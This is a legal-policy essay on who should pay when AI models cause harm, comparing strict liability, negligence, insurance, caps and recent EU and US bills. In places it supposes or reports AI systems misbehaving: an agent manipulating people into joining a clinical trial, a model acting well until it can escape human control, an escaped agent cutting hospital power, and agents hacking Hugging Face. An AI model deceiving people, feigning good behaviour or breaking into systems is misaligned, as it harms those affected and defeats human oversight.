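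The comparison with employees supports holding companies to the same rules for software as for people, but not to a stricter rule, since an employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort. Ramakrishnan accepts that treating AI systems like employees would at least cover fraud. But the wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan prefers would cover it too, and a 2023 decision by New York's highest court gives that duty some support. The court allowed a negligence claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider, because the bank should have known that he might.

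### When dangerous models become common

To impose strict liability without new legislation, a court would probably have to classify the release of a model as an abnormally dangerous activity. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson 2024) attempts this using the six factors in the older version of the test. Those factors fit blasting much better than they fit AI, even a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself.

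| Factor | Blasting in a town | Releasing a model that can carry out cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| High risk of harm to people, land or belongings | Yes | Disputed, and depends on the safeguards |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Yes, if an attack reaches a hospital or power grid |
| Risk remains despite reasonable care | Yes | Probably, since users can trick models into ignoring safeguards |
| Uncommon activity | Yes | Yes at first, but less so as other developers catch up |
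| Unsuited to its location | Yes | Hardly applies, because copies can run anywhere |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Depends on the job | Disputed |

The fourth factor, whether the activity is uncommon, is the most likely to change, and the Restatement (Third) makes it a requirement. Aircraft stopped being subject to strict liability partly because flying had become common. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in April 2026 that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of its newest model, and he expected open Chinese models to have them within a year and a half.

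Henson would drop the fourth and fifth factors, and Shavell has argued for years that common activities should not be exempt. They are right that an activity does not become safer because more people do it. A legislature could adopt their view, but judges bound by the existing test could not easily do so. Judges have also been reluctant to apply that test to companies that supply a dangerous thing for others to use.

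Dropping those factors would also make it more important to apply the others carefully. Henson's main example is a widely used health-care tool that chose White patients over Black patients for extra care. That is a serious injustice, but a hospital or developer can test for this bias and correct it, so the tool is a weak example of a danger that remains despite reasonable care. If it counts as abnormally dangerous, much ordinary software may too.

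If strict liability applied only to dangerous abilities, courts would need a way to identify them. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find weaknesses in sophisticated code, and one that can find them only in simple code. The first is clearly the most dangerous, but the difference is one of degree. To decide where strict liability begins, a court would have to weigh each ability's risks against its uses, as courts already do in negligence cases.

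The answer may also change as models spread. If attackers already have powerful hacking tools, publishing another could help defenders more than it helps attackers. Ramakrishnan cites the US government's cybersecurity agency, which reported in 2024 that security specialists generally believe open security tools do more good than harm.

Supporters can reasonably reply that the law often draws lines between differences of degree. They could also base liability on what a model has done rather than on its abilities. For example, a statute might impose strict liability when an AI agent breaks into a computer system without being told to and physical damage follows. Courts would then not have to decide how good at hacking a model must be before its release counts as abnormally dangerous. Such a statute would not cover attacks that people deliberately use models to carry out, so those would need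 a separate rule.

### Better than a doctor, worse than a rival

Suppose a model reads the scans of 1,000 patients who have tumours and misses 30 of them. The average doctor, counting both careful and careless ones, would have missed 50, and the best rival model would have missed 20. If the standard is perfection, all 30 misses count against the developer. If the standard is the average doctor, none do. If it is the best rival, the model falls short by ten misses, and the developer might owe money for those ten or for all 30.

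Perfection is the simplest standard, but it could lead hospitals to choose the more dangerous option. Suppose each missed tumour does $1 million of harm, and only ten of the doctors' 50 misses are negligent. A hospital that relies on doctors would face $10 million in claims. Under strict liability, the developer would face $30 million for its system's 30 misses and would have to include that in its price. The hospital might well keep its doctors, who would miss 20 more tumours than the system.

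Comparing the model with doctors avoids this, but Ramakrishnan points out that the comparison becomes circular once nearly all competent doctors use the model. Its error rate is then the profession's error rate, so the model can never fall below the standard. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott has proposed that AI should set the standard once it becomes safer than people. A developer's unchanged model could then become substandard on the day a competitor released a better one.

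For many tasks, there is no suitable person to compare the model with. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that accidentally burns down a house while running all its systems, a job no human does. The model could be compared with other AI systems, but it is unclear whether they would have to use the same kind of model, do the same work or have the same computing power. Self-driving cars raise far fewer of these questions, because people have driven cars on the same roads for over a century.

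Supporters of strict liability have a strong reply, that their rule does not need a standard of performance. The patient would have to show that the missed tumour harmed her, however many tumours doctors or rival models miss. The difficulty arises mainly under rules that depend on a defect, a malfunction or a comparison with an employee. Strict liability still has the problem of the hospital that prefers its doctors, and the most obvious solution is to make the hospital strictly liable for their mistakes too. The alternative is to make the developer pay only for tumours that a careful doctor would have found, but that would bring back much of the argument about negligence.

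### How much of the rule survives?

A general rule that developers must pay for every harm to which their models contribute does not work for general-purpose models, because these models have no fixed purpose and people can misuse them. Such a rule would make a developer pay for the crimes of a thief who learned from its model. Even supporters of strict liability usually propose a narrower rule.

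The other differences only limit where strict liability makes sense. Developers should not be strictly liable for dangers that someone else has added to a model, and harm to money, reputation or feelings needs separate rules. The "common usage" requirement is an obstacle for judges, but legislators can remove it. The choice of baseline is a serious problem for rules based on defects but a much smaller one for rules based on harm alone.

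The strongest remaining case for strict liability is physical harm to outsiders from a model's most dangerous abilities, especially when the model acts without instructions. If an escaped AI agent cut off a hospital's power, the injured patients would have a good argument for holding its developer strictly liable. The methotrexate patient's argument would be weaker because answering questions about medicines is an ordinary and useful ability. She would need a rule about malfunctions, and the fairest standard might be the one the pharmacy chain set when it offered her an assistant to answer such questions. That standard would give her a better claim against the chain than against the developer.

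## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer can pay?

The dangerous abilities that best justify strict liability could also cause more harm than a developer could ever pay for. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court would award. Its victims go without full compensation, and it has too little reason to be careful, because once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, it loses nothing more if the disaster is ten times larger. Negligence handles this problem somewhat better than strict liability, but neither rule works once the harm is large enough compared with what the developer has to lose.

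### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion disaster

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion and a model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose one of three safety regimes. The basic one costs $10 million and cuts the chance of that harm to 1 per cent, the advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5 per cent, and the comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1 per cent.

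Under strict liability, the developer can lose only its $5 billion. If it takes no precautions, its expected loss is 2 per cent of $5 billion, or $100 million, while society's is 2 per cent of $200 billion, or $4 billion.

| Safety regime | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic ($10 million) | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
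| Advanced ($50 million) | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive ($200 million) | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer will choose the basic regime, although the comprehensive one would save society another $1.61 billion. On these figures, a richer developer would choose the advanced regime if it had more than $8 billion to lose, and the comprehensive one if it had more than $37.5 billion.

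Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give the developer a "significant rational incentive" to adopt both of the more expensive regimes, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing. This is right about the advanced regime. If courts require it, the developer can comply for $50 million and owe no damages. Its cheapest alternative is to adopt the basic regime and risk being sued, which costs $60 million.

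The argument fails for the comprehensive regime. If courts require it, complying costs $200 million and falling short still costs only $60 million, so the developer will fall short. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only $100 million, so no threat of damages can make it worth spending $200 million. A negligence rule would lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime only if it had at least $30 billion to lose, not much less than the $37.5 billion needed under strict liability.

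The result for the advanced regime also depends on whether victims can prove causation. The advanced regime halves the chance of disaster compared with the basic one. If a disaster happened under the basic regime and nobody could trace its cause, the victims could show only a 50 per cent chance that the missing precautions would have prevented it, which is just too low to win. A developer that expected to win on this point would choose the basic regime and spend only $10 million.

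Ramakrishnan also thinks a company's lawyers have more influence under negligence than under strict liability, because they can tell managers that thorough testing may save the company from ruin in court. Careful testing is no defence under strict liability, so decisions may fall to businesspeople and programmers who worry less about risk. This is plausible but overstates the difference, since testing that makes a disaster less likely also makes bankruptcy less likely under strict liability.

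### Which developers could not pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, which Trout considers the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, because each has net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many start-ups could not. Trout is unsure about OpenAI, whose investors might respond to a disaster by putting in more money or by trying to get out. These judgments rest on 2025 figures, and Trout expects the start-ups' finances to change quickly.

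A developer's owners can lose more in a disaster than its victims can collect. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but most of its assets were probably its software and the skills of its staff. If a disaster destroyed that value, the victims might collect very little, but the owners would lose far more than $37.5 billion and so would have good reason to choose the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's example.

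Partly for this reason, Trout concludes that other pressures on the leading developers, especially the race for market share, matter at least as much. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. That is only a guess, and it does not address the largest disasters. Ramakrishnan also considers a model that could cause $1 trillion or $5 trillion of damage, depending on how the developer releases it. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would lose everything either way, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release.

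### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens. If an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been much worse, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. In Weil's example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate them for their injuries, and the punitive damages would reflect the danger of releasing a system that deceives people to complete its task.

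Weil explains the calculation in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan. The court would multiply the harm from the possible disaster by its probability when the developer released the system, and spread the result over the near misses that victims can sue for. Suppose releasing a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million per life, a figure Filan takes from US regulators, the disaster would do $10 trillion of harm, so the expected harm from the release is $1 billion.

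Punitive damages for near misses can cover the whole risk of a disaster only if near misses are much more common than disasters, because a developer can pay only so much each time. Weil believes insurance policies tend to stop at about $10 billion. If there were 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion disaster, courts could charge $10 billion for each near miss and developers would, on average, pay for the whole risk. If there were only ten, courts would have to charge $1 trillion for each, which no developer could pay. Weil accepts that in that case punitive damages would do little to prevent the worst disasters.

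Punishing near misses also helps prevent a disaster only if they have the same causes as the disaster. Weil notes that a more capable AI system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. A developer could then fix every small failure that courts punish without reducing the main danger. This is a serious weakness because the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe may give the fewest warnings.

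The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. OpenAI's agents did not touch any customer data, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Hugging Face has asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to improve the AI community's defences. Under Weil's proposal, a jury would also have to decide how much worse the attack could have been, and expert witnesses would probably disagree widely. Weil told Filan that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the damages they expect on average.

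US law is also an obstacle. Courts can currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits their size relative to ordinary damages. A legislature could remove the requirement of malice or recklessness but not the constitutional limit, so a billion-dollar punitive award for a small injury might not survive an appeal.

### Making developers insure

A legislature could instead require developers to carry insurance. Suppose the developer in Ramakrishnan's example had to buy $20 billion of coverage on top of its own $5 billion, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out. With the basic regime, the developer would spend $10 million on safety and $200 million on premiums, and expect to lose $50 million of its own money, for a total of $260 million. The total would be $175 million with the advanced regime and $225 million with the comprehensive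 one. The developer would therefore choose the advanced regime, which halves the chance of disaster but is still not the best choice for society.

Even this improvement depends on the insurer lowering the premium when the developer adopts a safer regime, as it would when the sawmill puts guards on its blades. Without a long accident record, the insurer would have to judge each regime through inspections and tests.

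Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, thinks a compulsory scheme could work if it covered only catastrophic risks from a few major developers. Trout prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally one the developers own together, because competing insurers might win customers by scrutinising them less. The scheme would not let a developer rely entirely on a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company.

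Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarises, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of insisting on better security. Insurers also routinely reimbursed customers for ransoms, which may have encouraged more attacks. Trout's single insurer would have no competitors, but it would still have to learn to judge an AI developer's precautions.

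### Insurance for AI harms in 2026

Many insurers are withdrawing from AI. Most business policies did not mention it, and brokers generally expected them to cover ordinary AI accidents. In January 2026, insurers gained the option to add a standard exclusion for generative AI to general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed to exclude AI during the year and that state regulators approved over 80 per cent of requests. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the applicants, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because of an unproven allegation.

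Insurers do not always use the exclusions they get approved. AIG, for example, obtained permission but said it had no current plans to apply its exclusion. Still, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that exclusions were continuing to spread through general and professional liability policies and that most businesses had not checked their own. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) quotes the insurance specialist Erin Kenneally, who believes most companies have not bought separate AI policies either. Kenneally has a commercial interest, since her new company plans to help insurers price AI risks.

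Insurers have two main difficulties. First, the size of a loss is very hard to predict. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Second, a fault in one widely used model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once. Insurers normally pay the few policyholders who have accidents with premiums from the many who do not, which does not work if they all have the same accident.

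A small market for AI insurance is developing in place of the old cover. Armilla sells policies of up to $25 million, and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, offers up to $50 million to customers that pass an outside safety assessment. Munich Re pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. CSIS cites a report that one developer, OpenAI, had obtained cover of up to $300 million, which would pay 0.15 per cent of a $200 billion loss.

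Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Suppose the software firm behind the medication assistant had paid its model's developer $100,000 over the previous year under similar terms. If the model's mistakes poisoned fifty patients and the firm had to compensate them, the firm could generally recover no more than $100,000 from the developer. The patients could still sue the developer directly, because they did not sign the contract.

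Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about uninsurable AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". They point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialised market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about injuries like the methotrexate poisoning, although the cyber market took about twenty years to mature. Their argument is much weaker for catastrophes. Trout notes that ordinary policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, whether or not AI is involved.

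### The nuclear model

Private companies were reluctant to build nuclear power stations in the 1950s, partly because an accident could have ruined them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a reactor must pay for all damage to the public, even if a supplier caused the accident, and must give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the Act caps what the industry owes. Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out the current amounts:

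| Layer | Who pays | Amount for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, about $158 million for each reactor | $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5 per cent more | About $750 million |
| Anything above $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

Owners paid an average of about $1.5 million per site for the first layer in 2025, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the NRC, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The largest claims so far followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, for which insurers paid about $71 million, including legal costs. No accident has reached the second layer. If one did, owners would pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year, so victims might wait more than six years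 for all the money.

Critics regard the cap as a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a version of this system for AI catastrophes. The developer would be strictly liable up to a cap, would have to carry insurance, and would be the only company victims could sue. Victims would not need to work out which of several companies was responsible, and insurers would know the most they could lose.

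Weil objects that a cap on liability makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to prevent disasters, a developer should have to consider the whole risk. Weil adds that regulators know how to make nuclear reactors safe, so they can rely on detailed safety rules as well as liability, but nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced AI safe.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so a cap well above the developer's own wealth, backed by compulsory insurance, would increase the amount at stake. This is true of a developer with $5 billion, but not of the largest companies. A company with $200 billion to lose would choose the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's example if its liability were unlimited. With a $20 billion cap, it would choose the advanced regime, which would cost it $150 million, compared with $220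 million for the comprehensive one. The cap would make the richest developers less careful, unless legislators set it according to each company's wealth.

The second layer would also be hard to copy. If five AI developers shared a $15 billion layer equally, each could owe $3 billion for a rival's mistake. They would have a strong reason to watch one another, but a careful developer might reasonably resent paying for a reckless one. CSIS points out that reactors have known locations and a single regulator, while businesses use AI models in millions of places. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what would count as an "AI incident". For example, an electricity company's carelessness might also have contributed to a power cut that followed an AI-assisted cyberattack.

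### Public funds

A public compensation fund could pay victims even if the developer were bankrupt. Ramakrishnan thinks there is a case for one, especially if AI leads to mass unemployment, but sees no obvious reason to limit it to injuries from AI. A fund can also help keep useful products on sale. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits the American vaccine scheme's protection of manufacturers with reviving research and bringing several new vaccines to market.

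If taxpayers financed the fund, the developer in Ramakrishnan's example would still choose the basic regime. Trout suggests that the government could instead charge developers according to the risk of disasters that private insurers will not cover. The developer in the example can pay $5 billion, which leaves $195 billion uncovered. The government would charge 1 per cent of that, or $1.95 billion, under the basic regime, but $195 million under the comprehensive one. The comprehensive regime would then cost the developer $400 million in total, much less than the alternatives, so the developer would make the right choice.

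The charge would be hard to set because no government can currently tell whether a model has a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the charge would be ten times higher in the first case.

### Safety rules set in advance

A regulator could forbid the developer to release its model without the comprehensive regime. The developer's wealth would not matter, because if it didn't comply, the developer would lose the right to sell the model instead of facing a small chance of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan considers such rules urgent and believes liability cannot replace them. Government agencies or independent experts would check that developers were properly investigating and reducing the risks of their models.

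Weil doubts that regulators could write adequate rules for systems that even their developers do not know how to make safe. But Weil would consider requiring approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs, if near misses were too rare for punitive damages to work.

Weil's doubts are a good reason not to write particular safety techniques into law. They are a weaker objection to requiring approval before release, because the regulator could make the developer show that its model was safe enough. The regulator would have to judge how likely a disaster was, but so would a jury awarding punitive damages for a near miss, or an insurer setting a premium. Weil also told Filan that any new safety rules should expressly preserve the right to sue. Otherwise, a developer that met the minimum requirements might escape liability for dangers the regulator had missed.

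## Which laws and bills would make AI developers pay without proof of fault?

From 9 December 2026, European Union law makes AI developers pay for certain injuries even if they were not careless, but only if the system was defective. In the United States, legislators have proposed measures ranging from strict liability for AI catastrophes to immunity for developers. Most of these proposals are still bills or drafts, and several called strict liability would require the victim to prove a defect.

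### Europe's product liability directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 product liability law. Member states have until 9 December to write it into national law, and it covers products that come onto the market after that date. A medication assistant already on sale in November stays under the old law, which left it unclear whether software was a product at all. If the company later changes the assistant substantially, for instance by retraining it, the changed version counts as a new product.

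The new directive lists software as a product and treats AI developers as manufacturers. The maker of a defective component is also liable, so a developer may have to pay for harm from an app that another firm built on its model. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control is liable as a manufacturer too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative. People who give away open-source software non-commercially are exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

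Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and the loss of personal files. They can also recover income lost because of one of these harms, but not purely financial losses or damage to reputation. The Munich publisher described in Google's AI Overview as running a scam would therefore have no claim.

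The victim must prove the harm, the defect and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, or than the law requires. This test is close to the American consumer expectations test and just as hard to apply to a chatbot with thousands of uses, but it does not depend on how careful the manufacturer was. Suppose, as before, that careful developers' models still give a weekly dose as a daily one 12 times in every million answers. The patients who receive those answers get nothing in negligence, but they can win under the directive if a court decides that people are entitled to expect a medication assistant to know a standard schedule.

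The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a victim presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant records, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. An instruction to swallow fifty methotrexate tablets would probably count as an obvious malfunction, but the more plausible mistake of confusing weekly and daily doses might not.

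A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove. The victim then has to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely, and the company has to rebut the presumption. This could help victims a lot in Germany, where judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, but it would help much less in Ireland, where courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities.

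Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence would be weak in the methotrexate case, because developers know that models sometimes get doses wrong. It could be much stronger for a model that behaves in a way nobody had foreseen. The directive may therefore be least strict for the failures where Gabriel Weil thinks strict liability is most necessary.

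The developer might also argue, as a maker of exploding bottles could not, that its model gave the patient information rather than a defective product. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's highest court rejected a claim under the old law by a newspaper reader who had followed a mistaken health tip to leave grated horseradish on her foot for hours instead of minutes. The comparison is not very convincing, since software composed the patient's answer and the fault lay in how that software worked.

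The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have applied to claims under national negligence law, so it would still have required fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had been careless, the court could also have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's output. The proposal would have helped victims such as the publisher, whose losses fall outside the product liability directive. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

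### The AI LEAD Act

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing American liability law than write new safety rules. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks take this view. Legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak, and that few precedents establish how careful AI companies must be.

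The *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal right to sue. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). Durbin argues that the prospect of lawsuits will force companies to design their products with safety in mind (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

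Under the bill, an injured person could win by proving that the developer was careless about the system's design or warnings, or that the system fell short of an express promise. A developer would also be strictly liable, even after taking "all possible care", if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when it was sold. This rule is almost the same as section 402A of the Restatement, which American courts adopted in the 1960s and later found hard to apply to designs.

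The bill does not define a defective condition for the strict claim. For the careless design claim, it requires proof that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable", and it lets a court infer a defect from an accident of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. Judges would have to decide whether these provisions also apply to the strict claim. If they required proof of an alternative design for both claims, the strict claim would add little. If they instead judged defects by what users expect, the methotrexate patient could win against a developer that had done everything reasonable.

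In other respects the bill is very broad. It defines a system's design to include the choice of training data, the testing and any "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not easily argue that a surprising ability was not part of the design. The harms it covers include financial and reputational injury and emotional distress. A consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent could therefore sue the agent's developer, which negligence law generally does not allow. The bill's headings refer to harm to businesses, but its list of those who can sue includes only individuals, groups of individuals and government lawyers. Companies therefore seem unable to sue under it, which would rule out a claim by Hugging Face against OpenAI.

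Under the bill, a deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer was in court and able to pay. If the developer was bankrupt or could not be brought to court, the deployer might have to pay instead. Businesses would have a good reason not to buy from developers that could not afford a large judgment. The bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability, and a court might well apply this to a cap of twelve months' fees.

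Developers would not have to warn adult users about obvious dangers, and they would not be strictly liable for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification. Complying with safety regulations would support a developer's defence but not guarantee its success. Victims would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. States could keep stronger protections.

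*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. That concern is a stronger objection to the bill's definition of harm than to its strict liability claim, because the bill's only limit on recovery for financial losses is the usual requirement of proximate cause.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a draft published in March 2026, would put a similar duty on both developers and deployers. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes it as a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, within something like a products liability framework. This is still a negligence standard, because it requires developers and deployers to take reasonable steps. The bill would override certain state AI laws but let states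 give people greater protection.

### Chatbots in New Jersey, bystanders in Rhode Island

New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 comes closer to making developers pay when there is neither fault nor a defect. According to Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, chatbot providers would be responsible for ensuring that their products do not injure users. They could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care, and even if they had not supplied the chatbot to the user directly. The bill covers both general-purpose and companion chatbots, and applies to distributors as well as developers.

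Read literally, this is broader than Traynor's rule for bottles, because a user would have to prove only that using the chatbot caused the injury. The developer would then be liable for the death of the lawyer in Ramakrishnan's example, who obtained dangerous information by truthfully describing his research. A court might avoid that result by reasoning that the bill classifies chatbots as consumer products, and that products liability has always required a defect. The bill's sponsors could prevent some litigation by stating whether a user must prove a defect.

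Users could recover their actual losses and legal costs, and companies could face civil penalties of $5,000 for each violation of specified requirements. The Assembly's public safety committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention or absence, and sent it to the appropriations committee, where it remained in mid-November. The bill follows a model bill by the advocacy groups Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, so other states may consider the same language.

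A rival New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 per violation if they failed to prevent certain harmful conduct, including offences involving children. Companies that had made reasonable efforts would have a defence, so the bill is fault-based, unlike the strict liability bill also before the state's legislators.

Rhode Island's S0358, introduced in 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach to A5607, because it would protect people who were not using the AI system. The developer would be strictly liable to them if the system did something that would count as negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a person did it. The bill would treat the system much like an employee. It did not become law in 2025.

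The incentive argument for strict liability is stronger for bystanders than for users, so it supports Rhode Island's choice of which victims to cover. New Jersey's bill addresses the injuries people have sued over, most of which involve users.

Several other states have considered narrower changes. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that bills in Illinois and New York would apply products liability to AI, while some states offer safe harbours to companies that follow recognised risk management practices. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. As the website Humanoid Liability points out, the law does not create strict liability, so the victim must still establish a claim in the ordinary way.

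### Liability for hacking by AI agents

OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face prompted a different group of proposals. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act around the time of a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill, but LaCasse wrote in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that it was planned.

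The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face civil and criminal liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew or should have known that the agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

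Hawley told the hearing that companies should be responsible if they make an agent "in a reckless kind of way" and it shuts down a hospital emergency room or a bank, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). His bill would therefore require proof of fault, though its penalties are unusually severe. OpenAI, for example, could defend itself by showing that the safeguards in its testing environment were reasonable by the standards of the time.

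Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked the senators to go further. He said hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human criminals in mind. He suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack, and he recommended strict liability when the attack causes serious physical injury or death. Strict liability would cover patients seriously hurt or killed when an attack cut a hospital's power, but not a bank's financial losses, for which victims would presumably still need to prove fault.

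Other Republicans on the subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. Senator Joni Ernst said that the country "must continue to innovate", and Senator Rick Scott stressed the need to stay competitive. American developers could be at a disadvantage if they had to pay for attacks by their agents and Chinese developers did not. But a liability law can apply to any company whose system causes harm in the United States. The AI LEAD Act, for example, would require foreign developers to appoint an American agent to accept lawsuits before offering their systems there. Collecting damages from a company with no American assets would be much harder.

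Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published another proposal on 7 October. Targeted News Service describes it as a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. Like Rhode Island's bill, it focuses on people who never chose to use the system.

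### Strict liability for catastrophes only

The most explicit proposal for strict liability comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act), a model bill for state legislatures, would make a developer pay for a catastrophe without proof of fault or defect.

The Act would apply if a developer's models caused one of the following:

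- at least 100 deaths
- substantial physical injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Deaths and injuries count if they come from a single event or build up over twelve months, and property damage counts over the same period. Only developers of general-purpose models would be liable, and only if they used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run, a figure that each legislature could change. The model must also be capable of causing such a catastrophe. If several such developers contributed to a model, the victims could recover the full amount from any of them. Deployers, application builders, cloud providers, universities and users would owe nothing under the Act, but other laws would still apply to them.

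The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims cannot prove negligence or a defect when a few companies control the evidence, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller firms. It also compares AI development with blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals, and says the law has always treated dangers of this kind as abnormally dangerous. The argument about evidence is good, but the law has been less consistent than the paper claims. New Mexico's rule on explosives does not cover storage, and a federal court refused to treat the manufacture of PCBs as abnormally dangerous. A legislature could still declare AI development abnormally dangerous without a precedent, which would remove the obstacle that judges face once powerful models are in common use.

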